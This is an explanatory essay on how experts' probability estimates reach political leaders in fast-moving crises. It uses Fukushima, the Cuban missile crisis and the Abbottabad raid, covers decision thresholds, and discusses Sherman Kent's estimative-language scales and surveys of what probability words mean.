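# Telling political leaders how likely something is in a fast-moving crisis

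## How an expert's uncertainty reaches a leader

In a fast-moving crisis, political leaders often have to act before anyone can establish the facts. They depend on specialists, such as intelligence analysts, engineers and epidemiologists, to tell them how likely something is and how far to trust the estimate. The crisis may be a nuclear alert, a reactor accident, an epidemic or, as in 2026, an incident with an AI system. Several people handle the estimate before the leader decides, and any of them can change it without meaning to.

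On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next afternoon, the building around its Unit 1 reactor exploded. The plant had run out of fresh water to cool the reactor, which left seawater. At a meeting in Tokyo that evening, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Haruki Madarame, who chaired the government's Nuclear Safety Commission, whether they should worry about "recriticality", a restart of the nuclear chain reaction. Kyodo News' *Kan denies having instructed TEPCO to stop seawater injection* (2011) reports that Madarame later told parliament he had answered that the possibility was "not zero". Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Tetsuro Fukuyama, who was in the room, said the ministers took this seriously as an expert's opinion and told the nuclear regulator to look into it and report within about an hour (Prime Minister's Office of Japan,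 *Press Conference by Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Tetsuro Fukuyama*, 2011).

### From evidence to an agreed view

An estimate depends first on which evidence reaches the person making it. When the tsunami knocked out the instruments at Fukushima Dai-ichi, the control-room crew for Unit 1 could no longer see whether its emergency cooling system was running. By 18:25 on 11 March they had judged that it was not working properly. The emergency centres at the plant and at the head office of its owner, TEPCO, believed until late that night that the system was working, so they ranked Unit 2 as the more urgent danger. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, the government's inquiry concluded that both centres could have spotted the failure soon after the tsunami if they had properly weighed what the crew told them.

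Someone then has to estimate a probability from the evidence. Doing this well takes both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match outcomes, so about 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Suppose an attack follows 20 of 100 border alerts, and two forecasters estimate the probability of an attack at each alert.

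| Forecaster | Stated chance of attack | Number of alerts | Attacks that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| B | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| B | 5% | 80 | 4 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but A only repeats the base rate, which is how often alerts of this kind end in an attack. A leader who hears "20%" from A learns nothing about the current alert in particular. B has separated most of the dangerous alerts from the rest. Someone could also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example by saying 60% before every attack and 40% before every false alarm, because an attack would follow every 60% forecast and no 40% forecast.

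Measuring either quality takes many forecasts. A crisis usually offers only one, and a single outcome cannot show whether 20% was a good estimate. Madarame's answer could not be checked at all, because he gave no number and "not zero" would have been correct whatever the reactor did.

Leaders rarely hear one expert's private estimate, because a committee or an agency usually settles on a common view first, and the spread of opinion tends to be lost. If three analysts put the chance of an attack at 10% and a fourth puts it at 70%, "about 25%" is a fair average, but the leader never learns that someone who read the same reports is alarmed. The choice of members matters too, because a group can agree on a sound answer and still leave out a risk that none of its members study. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's scientific committee, SAGE, defined the debate, but infectious disease specialists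 dominated the committee, and the government had no formal way to assess harm to mental health or education. This account comes from the BBC's summary of the official report announced in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

### From wording to retelling

Analysts then have to put their agreed view into writing. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2020) reports that after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, intelligence organisations adopted policies for stating probability, and virtually all of them chose set phrases tied to numerical ranges. "Highly likely", for example, might mean 80–90%. Without such a list, writers and readers each supply their own meaning. In 1951, Sherman Kent of the CIA discovered that colleagues who had agreed on a phrase disagreed widely about the odds it stood for. Dhami and Mandel favour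 numbers, but grant that analysts find them harder to produce and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them.

"Not zero" is so vague that it covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-three chance. Madarame said that he had used the phrase a number of times as a scientist, and scientists routinely use it to avoid ruling something out. But ministers who had watched a reactor building blow up a few hours earlier may well have heard it as a warning.

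The person who gives an oral briefing also chooses which possibilities to mention. On 13 March Madarame and his deputy agreed that the most frightening prospect was melted fuel bursting out of the reactor vessel under high pressure, perhaps piercing the outer containment as well. According to his timetable for that day, he explained a milder possibility to the politicians, the reaction of melted fuel with concrete. Both details come from a newspaper interview translated on a blog, EX-SKF's *Nikkei Shinbun's Interview of Haruki Madarame (4/7)* (2014). One line in a timetable is weak evidence that Madarame held the worse case back, although the blogger emphasizes the contrast. The next day, Madarame advised opening a valve because of that worse case.

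Unfounded reassurance can reach a leader in a briefing just as easily. Britain's Covid inquiry found that Health Secretary Matt Hancock gave the prime minister's office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that the department's senior civil servant, Chris Wormald, failed to correct it (Markson, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

When the question is technical, a leader and an expert may not have the same event in mind. Madarame knew that recriticality meant a chain reaction starting up again, not a nuclear explosion. He realised only when he read the politicians' own books that they had apparently all taken it to mean an explosion. "We were talking past each other, and we didn't even know it," he said. Even an exact probability would not have cleared up this confusion, because the politicians would still have taken it as the chance of a nuclear explosion.

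A lay listener also cannot check an expert's reasoning, and tends to judge the expert by manner instead. The inquiry's final report, the Cabinet Secretariat's *III. Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, describes officials in that seawater discussion who sat silent or gave ambiguous explanations. Kan and his ministers felt that these officials lacked technical knowledge, and came to distrust them strongly. Madarame recalls that Kan stopped believing him after the explosion and asked whether the commission had any other experts. The ministers had little means of telling whether an official was silent out of ignorance or out of an honest reluctance to guess.

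After Madarame's answer, the ministers decided to look into the doubt before approving the use of seawater. This seemed harmless because, by Fukuyama's account, TEPCO's representative had said that seawater would take some time to prepare. But the plant started pumping it at about 19:04, and nobody told the ministers. At about 19:25, TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office told head office by telephone that the office had yet to approve the pumping, and head office and the plant agreed to suspend it. The ministers' check had led TEPCO to decide to stop cooling a reactor in which, by its own later estimate, most of the fuel had already melted. The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, kept pumping anyway, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*.

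People changed the words again when they retold the story. In May the government announced that Madarame had pointed to a risk of recriticality. He objected that no expert would have put it that way, and the government changed the text to "not zero". By then some media had reported that Kan ordered a halt after Madarame told him of a "danger", a charge Kan rejected in The Japan Times' *Kan denies he pulled plug on seawater* (2011). Kyodo News, relying on a TEPCO document, reported a 55-minute halt, but according to TEPCO's later timeline, Yoshida pumped throughout. Nobody had taken minutes at the meeting; Fukuyama explained that the ministers were making judgments from moment to moment. Madarame told parliament in 2011 what he had answered, but said in the later interview that he did not remember the question.

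### How likely, and how sure

Likelihood is the stated chance that something is true or will happen. Analytic confidence is a statement of how well founded that chance is. On 16 October 1962, when CIA briefers showed President John F. Kennedy photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, both were high on one point. Kennedy asked how they knew that these were medium-range ballistic missiles, and the photo analyst Arthur Lundahl replied, "The length, sir," in the wording of the History News Network. The analysts had measured the missiles at about 67 feet and could compare them with missiles that the Soviet army had paraded through Moscow. (They were less sure whether the range was about 700 miles or 1,100, because they could not tell if the nose cones were on.)

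The next question was whether the missiles were ready to fire. The CIA's missile specialist, Sidney Graybeal, said no. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went further, saying that since nobody had found a store of warheads, it seemed "extremely unlikely" that the missiles were ready or would be within a day or two. He gave a very low likelihood, but the evidence did not justify much confidence in it. The transcript in John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) shows that the analysts had no up-to-date photographs of the whole island, so the failure to find warheads was fairly weak evidence. Graybeal had also said minutes earlier that if the Soviet crews had already checked their equipment, they could prepare one missile in two to three hours. McNamara gave his reason openly, but nobody in the room said how strong it was. Graybeal later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster,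 that what briefers don't know matters as much to a president as what they do know.

### What a crisis changes

Estimates go through most of these steps in ordinary times too, but then somebody usually has weeks to notice a mistake, whereas Kan's regulator had about an hour. The high stakes of a crisis also make leaders rely on single estimates more than is reasonable. McNamara insisted that the United States plan any air strike for a date before the missiles became operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them before launch. The choice of a strike therefore depended on the estimate of when the missiles would be ready. In the same discussion, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that knowledge of the timing would ever be good enough (John F. Kennedy Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*).

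Precedents are few. Lundahl told Kennedy that his analysts had never seen an installation of this kind, even in the Soviet Union. Without earlier cases, the analyst has no base rate and the leader has no record to judge the analyst by. New evidence also keeps coming in. Film from two more flights over Cuba was due that evening, and Kan's group learned of the Unit 1 explosion from a television report. A briefing can be out of date before it ends, and a leader who hears a changed estimate may not know whether the facts have changed or the expert has reconsidered.

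Fear of blame influences how advisers word their answers. If they rule something out and turn out to be wrong, they have to answer for it in public, but nobody can prove "not zero" wrong. Madarame's own explanation for his answer, that scientists talk like this, is at least as plausible as fear of blame.

A leader may also hear only one sentence. On the night of 14 March TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers to say that if Unit 2 grew progressively worse, he would not rule out evacuating the plant. Yoshida meant to keep the staff who controlled the reactors on site, but Shimizu did not clearly say so. By the time the ministers called in their advisers, the message had become that TEPCO wanted to abandon control of the reactors and pull everyone out. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano took this to Kan at about three in the morning, and Kan refused at once. An hour later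 Shimizu told Kan that TEPCO had no such plan. By the Cabinet Secretariat's account, Shimizu had left out the exception for reactor staff and his listeners had dropped the condition about Unit 2 within a few hours, even though the ministers thought lives far beyond the plant were at risk.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers know about these steps from several kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses. Decision theory can be used to work out what a leader needs to hear, but it assumes that the leader has settled priorities and reasons consistently. Surveys show how differently readers interpret probability words, but most ask about phrases on paper with nothing at stake. Archives and official inquiries show how leaders behaved under real pressure, but the cases are few, historians tend to choose them because something went wrong or nearly did, and the record may rest on the memories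 of people with reputations to protect. Experimenters can change one word and measure the effect, but their subjects seldom have to live with the result. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) drew some of its subjects from Canadian military intelligence, but none were heads of government. Scoring forecasts is the only direct way to measure calibration and discrimination, but it requires large numbers of predictions with clear outcomes. The scores therefore come mainly from routine analytical work and are weaker evidence about the rare, hurried judgments of a crisis.

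## What decision theory says a leader needs to be told

Decision theory is the study of how to choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain. Given the probabilities and the leader's priorities, it shows which differences in an estimate would change their choice, and an adviser has to make those differences clear.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a government fears an attack on a border town. Evacuating the town would do 10 units of harm, whether or not the attack comes. An attack with people still in the town would do 100. The units can include any harm the leader is willing to measure on one scale, such as deaths, lost money and panic. For simplicity, assume that evacuation would prevent all the harm from an attack.

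If p is the probability of an attack, C the cost of evacuating and L the loss that evacuating prevents, then leaving people in their homes has an expected cost of p × L, and evacuating them costs C. The leader should therefore evacuate when pL is greater than C, which is when p is greater than C/L. That ratio is the decision threshold, and here it is 10/100, or 10%. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the same rule to work out what weather forecasts are worth. One of their examples is a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane.

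An analyst now tells the leader that an attack is "unlikely". If the leader takes this to mean 5%, staying put has an expected loss of 5, which is less than the 10 lost by evacuating, so the town should stay. If the leader takes it to mean 25%, the expected loss from staying is 25, and the town should evacuate. Both readings are plausible. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed using "unlikely" for about one chance in four and "almost certainly not" for 5% or less. A leader who had never seen his list could easily take "unlikely" to mean "almost certainly not", and do the opposite of what the analyst's estimate called for.

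A misunderstanding of the same size can also be harmless. A leader who hears 60% when the analyst meant 80% evacuates either way, because both estimates are above the threshold for evacuating. The analyst often doesn't know where the threshold is, because it depends on consequences that the leader has to weigh. One threat can require several decisions with different thresholds, and extra patrols might be worth sending at a probability of only 1%.

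When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold is tiny. If an attack would cause a loss of 10,000, evacuation makes sense at any probability above 0.1%. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser point out that when US intelligence agencies call a probability "remote", a reader cannot tell whether they mean one chance in ten or one in a million. At these stakes, only the first would justify evacuation.

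A low threshold also means that most justified precautions turn out to have been unnecessary. If the leader evacuates whenever the chance of attack is 25%, nothing happens three times out of four. Analysts may be tempted to report 5% as 15% because an attack would be so terrible. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this confuses how likely an outcome is with how bad it is. The figure of 100 already includes the harm of an attack, so the analyst would be counting it twice, and the leader would evacuate the town even though the analyst's real estimate was too low to justify it.

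The rule is a simplification. If evacuation prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%. If the enemy might read an evacuation as preparation for war, evacuating changes the probability of an attack, and the leader needs two estimates, one for evacuating and one for not evacuating. The rule also minimises the average loss over many decisions, which may not be what a leader facing a single catastrophe needs. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with the same cost ratio of 1 to 10. The forecaster kept the average loss lowest by giving false alarms on 8% of the days when nothing happened. Limiting losses in the very worst months meant raising that figure to 23%. A leader who is more worried about a catastrophic loss than about unnecessary precautions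 therefore has a reason to act at a probability somewhat below 10%.

### When a day's delay is worth the risk

Usually the leader can also wait. Suppose the chance of an attack is 25%, high enough that evacuating now is better than doing nothing, but results from a reconnaissance flight will arrive tomorrow. Whether to wait depends on what the flight could reveal and on the risk that the attack comes first.

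| What the flight could do to the 25% estimate | Expected cost of waiting, leaving out an attack during the day | Highest risk of an attack that day at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Move it to 20% or 30%, with equal chances | 10 | None |
| Lower it to 5% (two chances in three) or raise it to 65% (one in three) | 6.7 | About 4% |
| Settle the question | 2.5 | About 8% |

In the top row the leader would evacuate at either 20% or 30%, so the flight cannot change the decision and there is no reason to risk waiting for it. In the bottom row the leader evacuates only if an attack is coming. That happens a quarter of the time, so the average cost is 2.5, which is 7.5 less than evacuating now. But an attack during the day costs 100, which is 90 more than an evacuation would have cost. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of an attack during the day is below about 8% (7.5 divided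 by 90). The middle row works in the same way, except that a leader who hears 5% and stays put will sometimes be wrong.

A leader who hears only "25%" cannot decide whether to wait. The adviser also has to say how far the estimate might move and by when, because the danger grows with every day of delay.

Friedman and Zeckhauser call this property "responsiveness". They illustrate it with the spring 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They imagine three briefings for President Barack Obama, each putting the chance at 70%. In the first, analysts have exhausted their sources, and another month of study would leave the figure between 60% and 80%. In the second, new information will probably raise it to 80%, but might lower it to 50% or, less likely, show that he isn't there. In the third, analysts have an even chance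 of settling the matter within the month. Obama would have had much more reason to wait after the third briefing than after the first.

In all three, the possible later estimates average out at 70%. They have to, because an analyst who expects new evidence to raise an estimate should raise it today. This gives a leader a handy check. If an adviser puts the chance at 25% but expects it to look worse tomorrow, the adviser already believes in a higher number. (The facts may also change in the meantime, for instance if bin Laden noticed the surveillance and fled. That is a risk of waiting, and a separate matter from what analysts might learn.)

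### Three meanings of "confidence"

Intelligence agencies usually describe analytic confidence as low, moderate or high. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that these labels combine three things that can vary separately. The first is the reliability of the evidence, meaning how much a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed. A doctor may call a disease very unlikely because it is rare or because several tests came back negative, but only the second judgment rests on much evidence about the patient. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how widely informed people could differ. The third is how responsive the judgment is to new information.

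For the border town, only responsiveness directly affects the calculation. An estimate of 25% is above the 10% threshold whether it is based on intercepted orders or a hunch. Disagreement among analysts makes no difference either, once the leader has combined their views. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain this with two urns, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and then draws a marble has a 60% chance of red, and acting on any other figure would favour one urn for no reason. By the same logic, if one analyst says 5% and an equally credible colleague says 25%, the leader should act on 15% and evacuate.

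Averaging gives a badly wrong estimate, however, when the analysts have seen different evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts both start by putting the chance of war at 5%. One learns that the suspect country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Each would raise their estimate further if they knew what the other had learned. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at about 84%, while a leader who averaged the two estimates would act on 35%.

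A leader should therefore be told about a disagreement mainly so that they can ask what lies behind it. Obama did this when the head of the CIA's bin Laden team gave a probability of 95% and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, gave 60%. Both had the same intelligence. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials had come to trust their methods after a run of successes, whereas he had worked on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and was wary of circumstantial evidence.

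The reliability of the evidence matters for a different reason, which is that leaders have to justify doing harm. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he could offer only "low confidence", because nobody had found the programme's other parts. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive strikes required an imminent threat, and decided not to attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser take this as proof that probability alone does not settle such choices. The case is less clean than that, since analysts also thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material. Bush could keep gathering evidence at little risk, so the arithmetic of waiting pointed the same way. (Israel bombed the site later that year.)

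At Abbottabad the evidence was weaker and the experts were more divided, yet Obama acted. He had asked for more intelligence in the autumn of 2010. By the following spring the CIA had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week made it more likely that the people in the compound would notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed.

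They also tested whether officials grasp these distinctions. They asked 223 national security professionals at the US National War College to read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel, and randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence. Responsiveness affected the officials' wish to delay far more than it affected their other answers, as the theory predicts. But even when analysts expected to learn little more, the officials were keener to delay if the analysts disagreed, scoring 5.0 on a seven-point scale against 4.3 when the analysts largely agreed. The researchers regard this as sensible. It is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which waiting for evidence that cannot change the decision gains nothing, though the officials may have hoped that the analysts would discuss their differences.

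### Mathematicians and poets

The subjective tradition in probability theory treats a probability as a measure of a person's belief, so even an event that can happen only once can have one, though many people feel it can't. Suppose an analyst can choose between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if a certain foreign leader falls this year, and the second wins if a marble drawn from an urn is red, where 30 of the urn's 100 marbles are red. An analyst who prefers the urn must think the leader's chance of falling is 30% or less. One could find the exact figure by changing the share of red marbles until the analyst no longer prefers either bet. On this view, the analyst watching the border town has a number in mind, or could find one, whether or not it goes into the report.

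Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019) applies this to foreign policy. He argues that anyone who recommends an operation is already assuming that its chances of success are good enough to justify it, even if they believe, as some soldiers and scholars do, that war is too complicated for anyone to predict. Without some way to judge the chances, he adds, nobody could call one policy better than another. He also shows how vague wording can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had "a fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, and later put the odds at about three in ten. The commandant of the Marine Corps understood it to mean that the plan should work, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

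In the border town, the leader can decide from a number, because 25% is clearly above 10%. But the number is only as accurate as the analyst's judgment. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from NATO allies and partners and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. An analyst who says 3% when the evidence warrants 12% will leave the townspeople in danger. Writing "very unlikely" instead would mislead the leader just as badly, and nobody could measure the error afterwards.

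In this argument, Kent called himself a mathematician and his opponents "poets", which he meant as a mild insult. Their objections had some merit. One of them told him that he was trying to give language "a bogus precision". Analysts often have enough evidence to hint at something but too little to write "probably", and "may well" lets them hint. The poets also pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning a careful writer worked to convey. Kent granted this last point, but said he deplored it. Heard wrote in a 2019 review of *War and Chance* that the poets thought uncertain judgments required the full resources of the English language.

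A newer objection to numbers is that a leader who hears "25%" may suppose there is solid evidence behind the figure, and so act too readily, give the analysts too much weight or stop looking for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser call this "illusions of rigor" in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Their experiments largely contradicted these fears, but the worry is reasonable.

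For the border town, a poet might write that the enemy "may well be preparing an attack", because it has moved bridging equipment to the river, as it did last spring before withdrawing. Unlike a bare 25%, this sentence gives the leader a reason, a precedent and something for the reconnaissance flight to look for. But the leader still can't tell whether the chance is above the 10% threshold for evacuation. A poet who knew the threshold could write "likely enough to justify evacuation", but would then be making the leader's decision. The poets are right that a leader needs the explanation, but the writer could add "about one chance in four" without losing any of it.

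### "Possible", with no odds attached

Kent thought analysts could not put odds on everything. A foreign government may not have decided what to do yet, or may hide its plans so well that any figure would be invented. If such a matter was important, he wanted analysts to call it "possible" without a modifier. They were never to write "serious possibility" or "barely possible", because the modifier would imply odds they could not defend. Readers who saw "possible" would know to make contingency plans, provided analysts had not also used the word for trivial things.

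Kent noted with approval that scientists sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability", which is very close to Madarame's "not zero" at Fukushima. But Kent's rule works only if the listener knows it.

The leader of the border town cannot compare "possible" with 10%, and has to supply a number privately. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning, the leader should treat "anywhere from 0 to 100%" as 50%, at least when the decision cannot wait, and would then have to evacuate every town where an analyst had called an attack "possible". In practice, analysts nearly always know something. If one in fifty such alerts has ended in an attack, they can report a base rate of 2% and add that they have almost no evidence about this particular alert. The word "possible" on its own is a fair reason to spend a little on preparations and on finding out more, but a poor basis for an evacuation.

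Leaders may not accept an analyst's refusal to give an estimate. Kent complained that when analysts tried to decline, officials asked them what they were paid for, or threatened to go to somebody who knew less.

### Plans that work without odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Crises mostly involve uncertainty, and some of Knight's successors think advisers do harm by offering odds in them. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King make this argument about the estimates Obama was given of whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad. After hearing figures from 30% to 95%, Obama told his advisers, "This is 50-50." Friedman and Zeckhauser take this as his own estimate. They observe that four of the figures he heard averaged 69%, and suspect that he gave the low ones too much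 weight. Kay and King reply that he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability.

Obama's next remark, that he could not count on "any greater certainty than that", fits either reading. The disagreement also matters less than it seems, because if he thought the raid was worth ordering at a 50% chance, his threshold was no higher than that, and nobody needed to establish whether 60% or 95% was the better estimate.

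The history of Kent's office gives the sceptics some support. Kent hoped for a science of prediction, but Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning* describes the office's record as decidedly mixed. Planners who work on "deep uncertainty", where experts cannot agree on the odds or perhaps even on the possible outcomes, look instead for a plan that would work tolerably well in many scenarios. Suppose the border town could open shelters and bring in buses at a cost of 3, which would cut the damage from an attack from 100 to 12.

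| Plan | Cost if no attack | Cost if attack | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Shelters and buses | 3 | 15 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Evacuate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The shelters are the best choice at any probability between about 3% and 58%, which covers both readings of "unlikely", so the leader no longer has to find out what the analyst meant by the word. An hour spent devising a plan like this could easily be more useful than an hour spent refining the estimate.

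The odds still matter when they are very low or very high. At 1%, doing nothing has a lower expected loss than acting, and a government that ignored probability would have to open shelters in every town an enemy could conceivably attack. The odds also matter in crises where there is no middle course, or none that officials can arrange in time.

Purdue, reviewing *War and Chance*, raises the harder problem that nobody can include a threat they are unaware of in a probability calculation. Planners cannot write a scenario for such a threat either. But a town that has opened its shelters and brought in buses may be better placed if the danger turns out to be a flood nobody foresaw.

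## What probability words mean, and the official scales

Intelligence analysts call words such as "probably" and "unlikely" estimative language. A probability scale is an official list of the numerical ranges these words stand for. Kent tried to introduce one at the CIA after a misunderstanding over a single phrase.

### A "serious possibility" of war

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued NIE 29-51, a National Intelligence Estimate on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. These estimates are the agencies' agreed written judgments. NIE 29-51 said the agencies could not determine which course the Kremlin would take, but that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists worked on the text, and a committee of the agencies approved it.

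A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken "serious possibility" to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the same question of his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

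The second discovery perhaps shook Kent and another Board member, a lawyer named Maxwell Foster, more than the first. An outside reader may easily misread a phrase, but the Board members had reviewed this one together without noticing that some of them expected an invasion and others did not. This was the 29th estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same flaw. The Soviet Union never invaded Yugoslavia, but that is only weak evidence that the member who said 20% had judged best.

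### Kent's table

Kent and Foster first picked 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, then saw that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. On their second try, they started with the numbers and allowed only five steps between impossibility and certainty.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
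| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The table is not quite consistent. An analyst could call an event "probable" at 85%, but the 15% chance that it won't happen falls in a gap between the bottom two rows. The table's 30% for "probably not" also differs from the one chance in four that Kent gave for "unlikely", which he counted as a synonym.

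Kent raised a more serious problem in a footnote. If an analyst believes there is a 30% chance that a danger exists, "unlikely" is the correct word, but it will probably sound much more negative than the analyst intends, since a 30% chance of danger is a good reason to pay attention. Kent's only remedy was to use a few more words. Researchers now use the term "directionality" for the way a phrase points the listener toward an event happening or not happening, apart from the number it implies.

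A few of Kent's colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, and others wanted it printed inside the back cover of every NIE. Many ignored it or laughed at it, and the "poets" attacked the whole idea. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pressing people individually.

By 1964 Kent thought a printed glossary would have been impractical anyway. Analysts could not write readable prose with only five phrases, so they used a growing list of synonyms. Kent recalled that General Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, introduced "we believe" as an equivalent of "probably". Kent asked who was going to tell Smith that a revision he had just written broke the rules. The synonyms also caused trouble when analysts combined them. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" could mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Kent thought only "likely"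 should count.

Other specialists already had their own conventions. For example, photo interpreters called a site a "possible" airfield when an airfield was more likely than the other uses they had considered. Kent would have written "probable", because he reserved "possible" for matters on which he could give no odds. A policymaker who read both kinds of report would have needed to know which office had written each one.

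Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted 50 probability words in the key judgments of NIEs from the 1950s to the 2000s and found little consistency over the decades. The most common by far was "will", with more than 700 uses. Kesselman objects that intelligence should never express complete certainty.

### What analysts and their readers meant

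Kent's table records what he thought the words should mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of what people actually meant by them. Wark sent a questionnaire to analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a simpler version to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. In all, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied.

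The main part of the survey listed 41 expressions. For each one, respondents marked a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, or "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within 10 percentage points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% chose "Not Applicable". Sixteen expressions met both conditions. The table gives some of the results.

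| Expression | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most frequent answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
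| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" clustered around two different values, and most fell between 25% and 95%. More than a decade after the Yugoslavia estimate, the phrase was still about as ambiguous as Kent had found it. The result for "possibly" is harder to interpret because Wark recorded the midpoint when respondents marked a range. Anyone who agreed with Kent that "possible" covers everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%, so the survey cannot distinguish them from people who took the word to mean even odds.

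Wark reports that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts, but his figures show a smaller and less consistent difference. He asked both groups about twelve of the sixteen consensus expressions, and the most common answer was the same for eight. For the other four, all expressing high probabilities, the policy officers' answer was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. For "serious possibility" it was 10 points higher, the opposite of what had happened in 1951. Disagreement within each group was much larger than the difference between them, so a leader would gain little by adjusting for a general tendency of readers to infer lower probabilities than analysts mean.

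Wark also tested 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names of people and countries changed. Analysts gave the more common expressions roughly the same values in a sentence as on their own, but they often disagreed about sentences that contained several hedges. In one, an analyst had written that changes to a country's forces "may well be less dramatic" than its leader's speech "might indicate", and that the government was not committing itself to a single weapon system. Wark asked how likely it was, given this sentence, that the forces would have such a system, and only 18% of analysts came within 10 points of the most frequent answer. He conceded that the longer sentences may have left respondents unsure what he was asking.

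People also interpreted words about time differently. Of those who answered, 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. A probability means little without a stated period, because an attack that is unlikely this week may be likely within five years.

Only one of the 303 respondents thought none of the expressions could be given a number, though Wark suspected that many people who disliked the idea had not replied. He had also run the survey informally, and could not rule out that people in the same office had compared answers.

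In a more recent survey, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart of people who might belong to an insurgent group. The chart used a phrase to show how likely each person's link to the group was, and nearly all the phrases came from the official British scale. Without seeing the official ranges, participants circled the percentage they thought each phrase meant. Their median answers for "unlikely" and "likely" were 30% and 70%, close to their meanings on the British scale. But their median for "remote chance", which means 5% or less on the scale, was 30%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. Their median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, higher than the 50% for "roughly even chance", although British analysts use "realistic possibility" for something slightly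 less likely than not.

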